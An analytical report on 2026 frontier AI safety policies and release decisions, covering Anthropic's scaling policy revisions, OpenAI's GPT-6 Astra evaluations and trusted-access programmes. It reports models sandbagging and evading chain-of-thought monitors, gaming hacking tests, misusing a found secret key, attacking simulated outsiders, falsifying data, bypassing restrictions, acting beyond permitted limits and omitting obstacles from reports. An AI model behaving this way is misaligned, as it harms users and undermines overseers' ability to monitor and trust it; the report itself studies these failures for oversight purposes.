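Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had similar difficulty with its threshold for AI research. On 10 February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but conceded that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment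 was more subjective than it would like.

The other problem was that some future safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security able to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model's weights was "currently not possible". If Anthropic had kept its promise and reached a level that required such security, it might have had to stop for years. It could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose.

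### What version 3 requires

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

The difference is clearest for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model argue strongly that even the most capable governments could not use it or steal it to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also show that its own employees, including its chief executive, could not misuse the model in this way. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment, improve its search for jailbreaks and publish the findings. Because this plan mostly describes work to do, Anthropic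 could complete it and still not reach the level of safety it recommends.

| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | AI Safety Levels and the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | More flexible tests and safeguards; a new threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | A new weapons threshold; two separate thresholds for AI research |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower ASL-3 security standard |
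| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Company plans separate from industry recommendations; safety roadmap and risk reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; a statement that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over external review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
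| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised threshold for AI research; fully unredacted risk reports for at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

The safety roadmap is a public list of goals. Anthropic does not treat them as hard commitments, but it grades its own progress and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it. In February 2026, for example, it set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October 2026. This suggests that public goals can still motivate safety work, though nothing in the policy would have stopped a release if Anthropic had missed the deadline.

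Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months. The report covers its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did. In it, the company must explain why it is continuing and whether the benefits justify the risks, whereas the old policy could require it to stop. If Anthropic determines between reports that it is using a much riskier model internally, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

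### When outsiders must check Anthropic's work

Anthropic must get an external review of a risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions themselves. The reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, see a version with almost nothing removed and publish their opinion of it.

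A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed, provided that automated research is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one year. Suppose that each year developers normally use three times as much computing power and get three times as much out of each unit. Effective computing power then grows 9-fold in one year (3 × 3) and 81-fold in two (9 × 9), so progress has doubled only if effective computing power grows 81-fold in a single year, not 18-fold.

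Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February and admits it is hard to apply. Version 3.4 added that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

Outsiders have questioned how Anthropic applied its threshold for automated R&D. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. The day before the announcement, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos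 5.2, had probably not crossed the threshold on its own.

METR's review is a good sign, because Anthropic gave a critic extensive access to private data and the critic published a disagreement. It also exposes a weakness in Anthropic's policy. Outside review becomes compulsory only when Anthropic decides it has crossed a threshold, so a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could delay that decision.

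### Who signs off at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each risk report and any resulting decision to develop or deploy a model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects a majority of the board. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

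The Trust gained more powers in April 2026. It can demand an external review, and Anthropic needs its approval to choose the reviewers. But the board approves changes to the policy and only has to consult the Trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his reading of the company's stock market filing, Zvi Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. He considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

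Employees provide another check. At least 200 of them must receive each risk report in full, and any employee can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy. At least one board member must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic must also hire an outside firm about once a year to assess whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

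At both companies, the chief executive can usually approve a release without a board vote. The main difference is that Anthropic requires a board vote when it wants to use other companies' risks to justify its own risks.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, cover help with weapons and cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the automation of AI research. The company's approach to models that might undermine human control is more exploratory. When a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before release and, for the AI research levels, also before large-scale internal use. The previous version named several internal councils that could approve the company's response, including an AGI Safety Council,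 but no outside body with a veto.

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, started from the harm a model could cause instead of the model's abilities. Under it, Meta would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a particular catastrophe and could not be made safer. It would keep a somewhat less dangerous model in-house. OpenAI says the framework partly inspired its own criteria for choosing which dangers to track.

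The framework xAI published in August 2025 relied more on numbers. For instance, the company aimed for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests on its tests. Anyone with access to the tests can check a limit like this, unlike a standard such as "sufficiently minimized". But the test score doesn't measure how likely a disaster is, so a model could meet the limit and still be too dangerous to release.

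### What happens when a rival is less careful

OpenAI starts from fixed requirements but can publicly relax them when a rival is less careful, provided it has rigorously confirmed the rival's lapse and shares evidence that its own safeguards are still stronger. The Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. If that risk is high, the group might accept weaker safeguards without formally changing the requirements. The public would learn of this only if OpenAI included it in its published reasons.

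Anthropic's clauses work in the opposite direction. Version 3 contains no general duty to pause, but Appendix A requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, unless it loses its lead first. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. Anthropic must then delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

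Neither duty applies when a competitor is close behind and careless. This is probably the most likely situation, and the one in which a pause would hurt Anthropic most. The first duty already looks hard to trigger. Anthropic now considers the research threshold met, but OpenAI and Google released their own flagship models within days of Anthropic's in November, so clear evidence of a safe lead would be hard to find. The second duty does not apply if even one competitor is careless.

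Appendix A also requires Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is much better than Anthropic's own and no more expensive to adopt. This could spread good ideas between companies, but Anthropic doesn't have to delay a release while it catches up.

### The dispute over the dropped promise

Anthropic's main defence of version 3 is that a careful company can make the world less safe by stopping alone. Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company after it made the original commitments, advocated for the change. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky believes that such specific commitments were a mistake and that Anthropic should set aspirational goals instead.

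In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with admitting openly and in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he argues that the company "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon". He expects governments and other developers to find it harder to trust a voluntary commitment from Anthropic, or perhaps from any AI company. In a second post two days later, he described flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle.

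The two sides are partly answering different questions. Karnofsky may be right that a unilateral pause would do little good, and Mowshowitz may still be right that breaking the promise was harmful. Companies will only slow down together if each believes the others will keep their word even when it is against their interests. Anthropic said it made the change because it could not be sure its rivals would stop too, which is the problem credible promises are supposed to solve. But a promise that everyone expects a company to break isn't credible either, and keeping it on paper would have misled people.

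The argument resurfaced in October 2026, when the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included version 3 in a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. Dario Amodei answered with his own list, which included holding back Mythos and filtering biology requests very aggressively. Zvi agrees in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that these steps came at substantial cost, but suspects that other considerations forced some of them.

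Amodei's examples are evidence that a company can be cautious without a rule requiring it. He gave another on 30 November, when he announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. No incident prompted the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. But outsiders can't rely on the company to make the same choice next time. Under version 2, an employee who saw a model cross a threshold without the required safeguards could point to a rule against releasing it. Under version 3, that employee can argue that the risk report is wrong, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can read the objection and release the model anyway.

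## Testing a model and judging whether it is ready

Whoever approves a release has to rely largely on test results. Some tests measure the most harm a model could do in the wrong hands, some examine how it behaves when nobody wants it to cause harm, and some attack its safeguards. A developer needs all three kinds because a model that can break into a bank's computers may never try to, and one that behaves well on its own may still help a criminal who asks cleverly.

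OpenAI published unusually detailed evidence about one such decision, the release of Astra. On 7 August 2026 it announced that the model might have Critical cybersecurity ability. It confirmed this on 1 September and began releasing the model, as GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Less than four weeks later, it decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

### What the model could do at worst

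A capability test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. If the model fails, the testers may have stopped too early or given it the wrong tools.

In its August announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concluded from a few days of early results and expert opinion that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in Astra. On that basis, it tightened security around the model straight away, 25 days before it was sure. Had it waited for proof, employees would have spent those weeks working with a possibly Critical model under weaker protections.

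The evidence grew stronger during August. On ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*. But part of that score may have come from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

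OpenAI's security experts then had Astra try to break into a widely used browser and an operating system. They could supervise the model but could not give it ideas. OpenAI reports that Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, although the experts later found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. The model needed another 12 hours to break into the official version. It also gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

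Irregular, an outside security lab, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully protected target. Irregular's results alone would have made the Critical designation harder to justify. The two sets of tests used different targets, and OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 helper agents at once. A success seen by one careful team is a better guide to what an attacker might manage than another careful team's failure to see one.

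Refusals can also hide what a model is able to do. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, well below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. But many of the lost points came from refusals, and when OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology, partly because of such adjusted scores. It found no sign of Critical ability in biology, but the passing marks for those tests are preliminary and rest partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

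Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that every model it checked had tried to cheat on its hacking tests, for example by exploiting the test environment instead of solving the problem. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

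A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it sandbags without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did.

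Even specialists can underestimate how capable new models will be. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the version OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt it finished. AISI tested the models without their public safeguards, and it still regards the results as a lower bound on their abilities.

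### How the model tends to behave

A behaviour test gives the model a task, leaves it an opportunity to overstep, and records what it does. OpenAI built one such test after the July incident at Hugging Face. The test paired very difficult hacking exercises with a decoy, a second target that was easier to attack but outside the assignment. With safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoy in 56% of the tests OpenAI announced on 1 September, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol varies between publications, from 48% on the launch page *GPT-6 Astra* to 59.6% in a later rerun, while Astra's was zero each time.

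The decoy test covers only one kind of temptation, so OpenAI also ran a broader test using 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff's past work. It had each model replace the final turn of each conversation, while another AI system simulated the tools' responses. A monitor graded the result from 0 to 4. Grade 3 means a reasonable user would probably not expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it. In one example, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and it found a secret key and used it to read workplace messages without permission.

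Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 or above, or 0.063% of tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, or 0.135%. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI cautions that its employees' coding tasks differ from public use, so the comparison between the models is more reliable than either rate. If Astra's rate held for a million similar tasks a day, it would still receive about 630 serious flags each day.

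Small changes in a test's situation or wording can evidently change the results a great deal. Astra scored zero on the decoy test, but AISI, an outside tester, measured something very similar and got different results. It put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated outsiders in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500.

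The Vietnamese newspaper Thanh Niên, citing AFP, reports in *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn* that AISI published a study on 28 September in which Astra departed from safety rules more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model. Both can be right, because a model may improve in the situations its developer thought to test and get worse in others. But the study weakens any general claim that Astra is better behaved.

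Evaluators also struggle to tell whether a model behaves well because of its training or because it has recognised the test. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% of samples at a high effort setting, Astra's chain of thought included the possibility that it was in a test. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way.

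OpenAI tried to correct for this in its simulation. Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of those tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is reassuring, but the correction works only if a model writes down that it has recognised a test. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, argues that a model faking good behaviour could pass many of the tests OpenAI published.

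A model can also behave worse in a test than it would in real use because it suspects the situation isn't real. In AISI's exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it may have attacked only because it believed that nobody real would suffer. AISI was still running follow-up experiments on this when OpenAI released the model.

### Whether the safeguards hold

Developers test safeguards by attacking them, which the industry calls red-teaming. In its own automated red-teaming, OpenAI gave the attackers access to Astra's chain of thought and the company's internal safety policies, which outsiders cannot read. One part of this effort used an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time. It found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks, and OpenAI added fixes. Four private red-teaming firms, which could see what each layer of safeguards had blocked,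 found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

These are good results, and OpenAI gave its testers advantages that most criminals lack. But there are far more criminals than testers, and they have no deadline. OpenAI thinks any model of this type probably has some widely reusable jailbreaks, and its testing aims to make them hard to find.

An attacker who can try repeatedly is much more likely to succeed. Gray Swan, a security firm, tested whether instructions hidden in a web page or file could make Astra act against its user. Within 15 attempts, an attacker would succeed in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Publishing only the success rate for a single attempt would make the same safeguard look much stronger.

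Astra also has a monitor that reads its chain of thought and actions and can stop a task. The monitor runs alongside the model, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes. To test the monitor, OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage simulated company systems while doing normal work. A specialised monitor that saw everything caught almost every attempt, but Astra sometimes kept the regular monitor from raising its most urgent alarm.

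Astra's chain of thought is also less revealing than its predecessor's. AISI found that Astra obeyed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could also solve harder mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning, and a monitor has less to read when a model works this way. AISI did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor.

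### The decision to release GPT-6 Astra

After hearing from the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch. Astra was much better at hacking than any model they had released, and its reasoning was harder to monitor, but they decided that its better behaviour and stronger safeguards outweighed both problems.

The case that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol is fairly strong. Many of OpenAI's tests support it, and people were already using the older model. But comparing the two doesn't show whether Astra was safe enough, because a model that is better at hacking can do more damage in a rare failure than a less capable model does in a common one.

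OpenAI argued that it could accept weaker monitoring because the model was better aligned. One weakness in this argument is that much of the evidence for better alignment came from behaviour tests, which become less reliable when a model can recognise them. Monitoring is supposed to catch what those tests miss, so it is worrying to lose some of it when the tests are also becoming less reliable.

Outsiders had little chance to raise this before the release because OpenAI published the full system card the same day. On 9 September, it revised the card to explain more clearly that an absence of failures in its tests "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI deserves credit for the correction, but it came after the release had begun.

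### How far clean results go

There is a simple way to calculate how much a run of clean tests can prove. Suppose that a model fails with probability p each time, and that the tests are independent. The chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

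(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 tests without a failure, a model's failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If people use the model a million times a day, it could fail up to 3,000 times daily. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 1,000 tests are too few to establish that.

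| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| 54,218 | 0.0055% | 55 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Two of these rows correspond to real results. In 20,000 runs, Apollo explained to Astra what harm false data labels would cause, and it saw none. OpenAI simulated 54,218 tasks, and none was flagged at grade 4, which it reserves for behaviour that seems to be part of a broader misaligned plan. This test is among the largest OpenAI reported, but it can't rule out dozens of such cases a day at the scale of public use.

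The bound also holds only if the tests resemble real use, and attackers deliberately use the model in ways that differ from the tests. Even if only one wording in a million defeats a safeguard, an attacker who finds it can use it a thousand times and post it online. From then on, the failure rate depends on how many people want to cause harm, which tests before release can't measure.

A model that recognises tests also weakens the bound. If it always behaves well when it notices a test, only the tests it doesn't notice provide information. At the highest effort setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. If the same share applied to 1,000 clean tests, only 494 would count, and the bound would double to about 0.6%, or 6,000 failures a day. If the model noticed every test, the results would set no limit. The bound also doubles if the graders miss half the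 failures.

Running more tests of the same kind doesn't fix these problems. Testers learn more from varying the situation, as AISI did, and from making tests hard to tell apart from real work. OpenAI's simulation made some progress on the second. When a judge model had to pick the real record out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

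### What outside testers can do

Outside testers have less reason than the developer to want a good result, but they depend on the developer for access. Apollo had three days with a nearly final version of Astra and could read its chain of thought on two of them. AISI also had limited time and could not finish testing how well monitoring works when Astra uses tools. In long simulated hacking exercises, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, got versions of Astra with and without safeguards, so it could test the model's abilities as well as its refusals.

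The US counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In August, the administration was still working out how to review models before release, and companies didn't yet know how long a review would take or who would see their models, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The government could still influence a launch informally. It asked for the limited preview of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI told officials which partners were taking part, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).

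METR has had deeper access than most outside testers, but its review of Anthropic's risk report came out more than three months after the date of the models it covered. The review was therefore more useful for judging the company's reasoning than for deciding whether to launch a particular model. METR does not appear to have had such access to Astra before its release, based on OpenAI's published results, and the main part of the Astra system card contains no results from METR or CAISI.

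None of these testers could stop OpenAI from releasing Astra. AISI's finding that the model had attacked simulated outsiders in 12% of runs appeared in the system card published at launch. Outside testers can persuade the company, and those with permission to publish their results can embarrass it. AISI and CAISI can also alert their governments. But the company still decides whether a worrying result is bad enough to delay a release.

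Giving testers more access also carries a risk, because the most informative version of a model is often the one with the fewest safeguards. AISI reviewed 122 of its test runs and found 19 actions outside the permitted limits, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, most in a single line of activity in late July, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. A second testing organisation reported similar problems on the same day, and some of the attempts to compromise other people's systems had succeeded, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In August, OpenAI promised to recommend security controls to the outside organisations that run its riskier tests.

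### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised limits and for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within those limits and "avoiding laziness". A lazy model gives up as soon as something goes wrong. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than earlier models, but Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

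A fault and a prohibition can look alike to a model in the middle of a task. Suppose a user asks it to update a sales report, and the file won't open. If the program has crashed, the user wants the model to try another way, but if the file is locked because the user isn't allowed to change it, trying another way is a violation. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks encourages it to get past both obstacles, and training that punishes every workaround teaches it to give up on both. The model has to learn which obstacles it may get around and when to ask.

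In another of OpenAI's tests, models encountered a warning or were refused access during office work. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the restriction in 64% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were minor, and OpenAI had switched off the controls that might have stopped the models. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in September, so it evidently did not require a rate of zero.

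It is unclear what standard the model had to meet. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision but noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what its two criteria meant. He called for independent oversight of such choices. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's in London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

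The decision is still evidence that test results can stop a launch at OpenAI. Holding back this model was probably easier than holding back GPT-6 Astra would have been, because customers could keep using the September version and missed only the improvements. OpenAI also went ahead with the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol at its developer conference, as Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi* reports.

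### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after withholding its predecessor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the company used the time between to establish stronger safeguards. Before letting more employees use the model for coding, OpenAI tested how the model behaved, isolated its research systems better and built Control Room, a central system that watches the models' tasks and can stop them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI also made the model refuse more high-risk requests after early tests showed that it resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra.

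Most of these changes concern the controls around the model. The evidence that OpenAI fixed the model's own two faults is much weaker. In the new system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which suggests that it stays within its limits roughly as well as the version already on sale. But it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and poor reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1.

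GPT-6.2 Astra may well report more honestly than the withheld model did, but comparing it with GPT-6 Astra can't show this. Nor can the comparison show whether OpenAI improved the model, relied on stronger controls or accepted a fault it had rejected in September. The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some of them it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi thinks similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground on alignment, because the same score is weaker evidence when the model is more aware of the test. OpenAI said it was investigating why the model leaves obstacles out of its reports.

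## Limiting who gets access

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to hold back a language model in February 2019. It announced GPT-2 but published only a small version, fearing that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and messages impersonating others. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then two recent graduates had trained and published a copy of about the same size, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This may be because the danger was always small or because the delay gave people time to prepare.

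When OpenAI released GPT-2, it mostly limited how much of the model the public could have. Developers in 2026 more often limit who can use a model's most dangerous capabilities. Under an approach called trusted access, they give vetted users capabilities that they block for everyone else.

### How trusted access works

OpenAI has published the most detail about its rules. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. The programme is now part of Daybreak, which OpenAI launched in May. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that the company added two levels, Blue and Red, on 10 August.

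Individuals and organisations can both apply. An individual must be an adult with a paid account and a physical security key, so that a stolen password isn't enough to get in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that OpenAI checks a government identity document. An organisation must describe its security work and how it plans to use the models. OpenAI then considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks, and how much the applicant could improve other people's security, and buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

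| Level | Who can have it | What OpenAI unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Nothing, so the normal safeguards apply |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on several models, but not on Astra, for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on Astra and other models, plus specialised cyber models, for authorised attack testing and research |

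The extra abilities are off by default, so approved users must also switch them on. The newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a separate approval, and organisations that use it through the API must connect from approved network addresses.

Someone's purpose is harder to check than their identity. A request to find a way into a company's network can look the same whether it comes from the company's security team or a thief. OpenAI therefore relies partly on a contract. Customers may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not share their access. They must report any suspected misuse, and they are liable if their own violations harm somebody else. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

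Security companies can use the models on behalf of their clients, but the clients never get direct access. Safeguards for this work can include logging, monitoring, human oversight and an agreed limit on what to test, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).

OpenAI does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse. A vetted employee can turn dishonest, and a criminal can take over an approved account, though OpenAI can then close it.

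OpenAI also decides when to widen access. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company planned to watch how a small group used Astra's cyber abilities, then extend them to Blue users once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration". After GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, Blue users still had only the standard safeguards on both versions.

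### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it withheld the model from the public. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the company explained that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It also believed that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

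Project Glasswing's launch partners got early access to the model so they could fix their own software. They were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. On its *Project Glasswing* page, Anthropic promises up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

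Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Anthropic gave no total for the flaws they had fixed, but it published a fuller breakdown for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

| Stage of the open-source scan on 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, and rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
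| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| High or critical flaws patched | 75 |

Of the model's findings that people checked, 90.6% were real flaws and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. If the unchecked findings are similar, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. But maintainers had patched only 75 serious flaws, or about 14% of those reported to them, which included some they had asked to receive unchecked. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives totals for flaws of every severity, with 1,596 reported and 97 patched.

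In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic answers that software makers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Publishing the details sooner would have helped attackers. Anthropic's answer is reasonable for figures from May, but it weakens as patches come out.

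Anthropic also admits that the maintainers, many of them volunteers, are overloaded, and that some asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies that fix their own code have done better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Business customers used the weaker, publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A less capable model can therefore do more for security than a more capable one if its users have the staff and authority to fix the flaws.

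Anthropic widened access on 2 June to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company wrote in its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed for general release. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public a week later.

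Anthropic gave only vetted partners access to the full hacking ability, through Mythos 5. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations after the government suspension, and also limited Mythos 5.1 to a small group of vetted organisations.

### Altman's criticism and OpenAI's own limits

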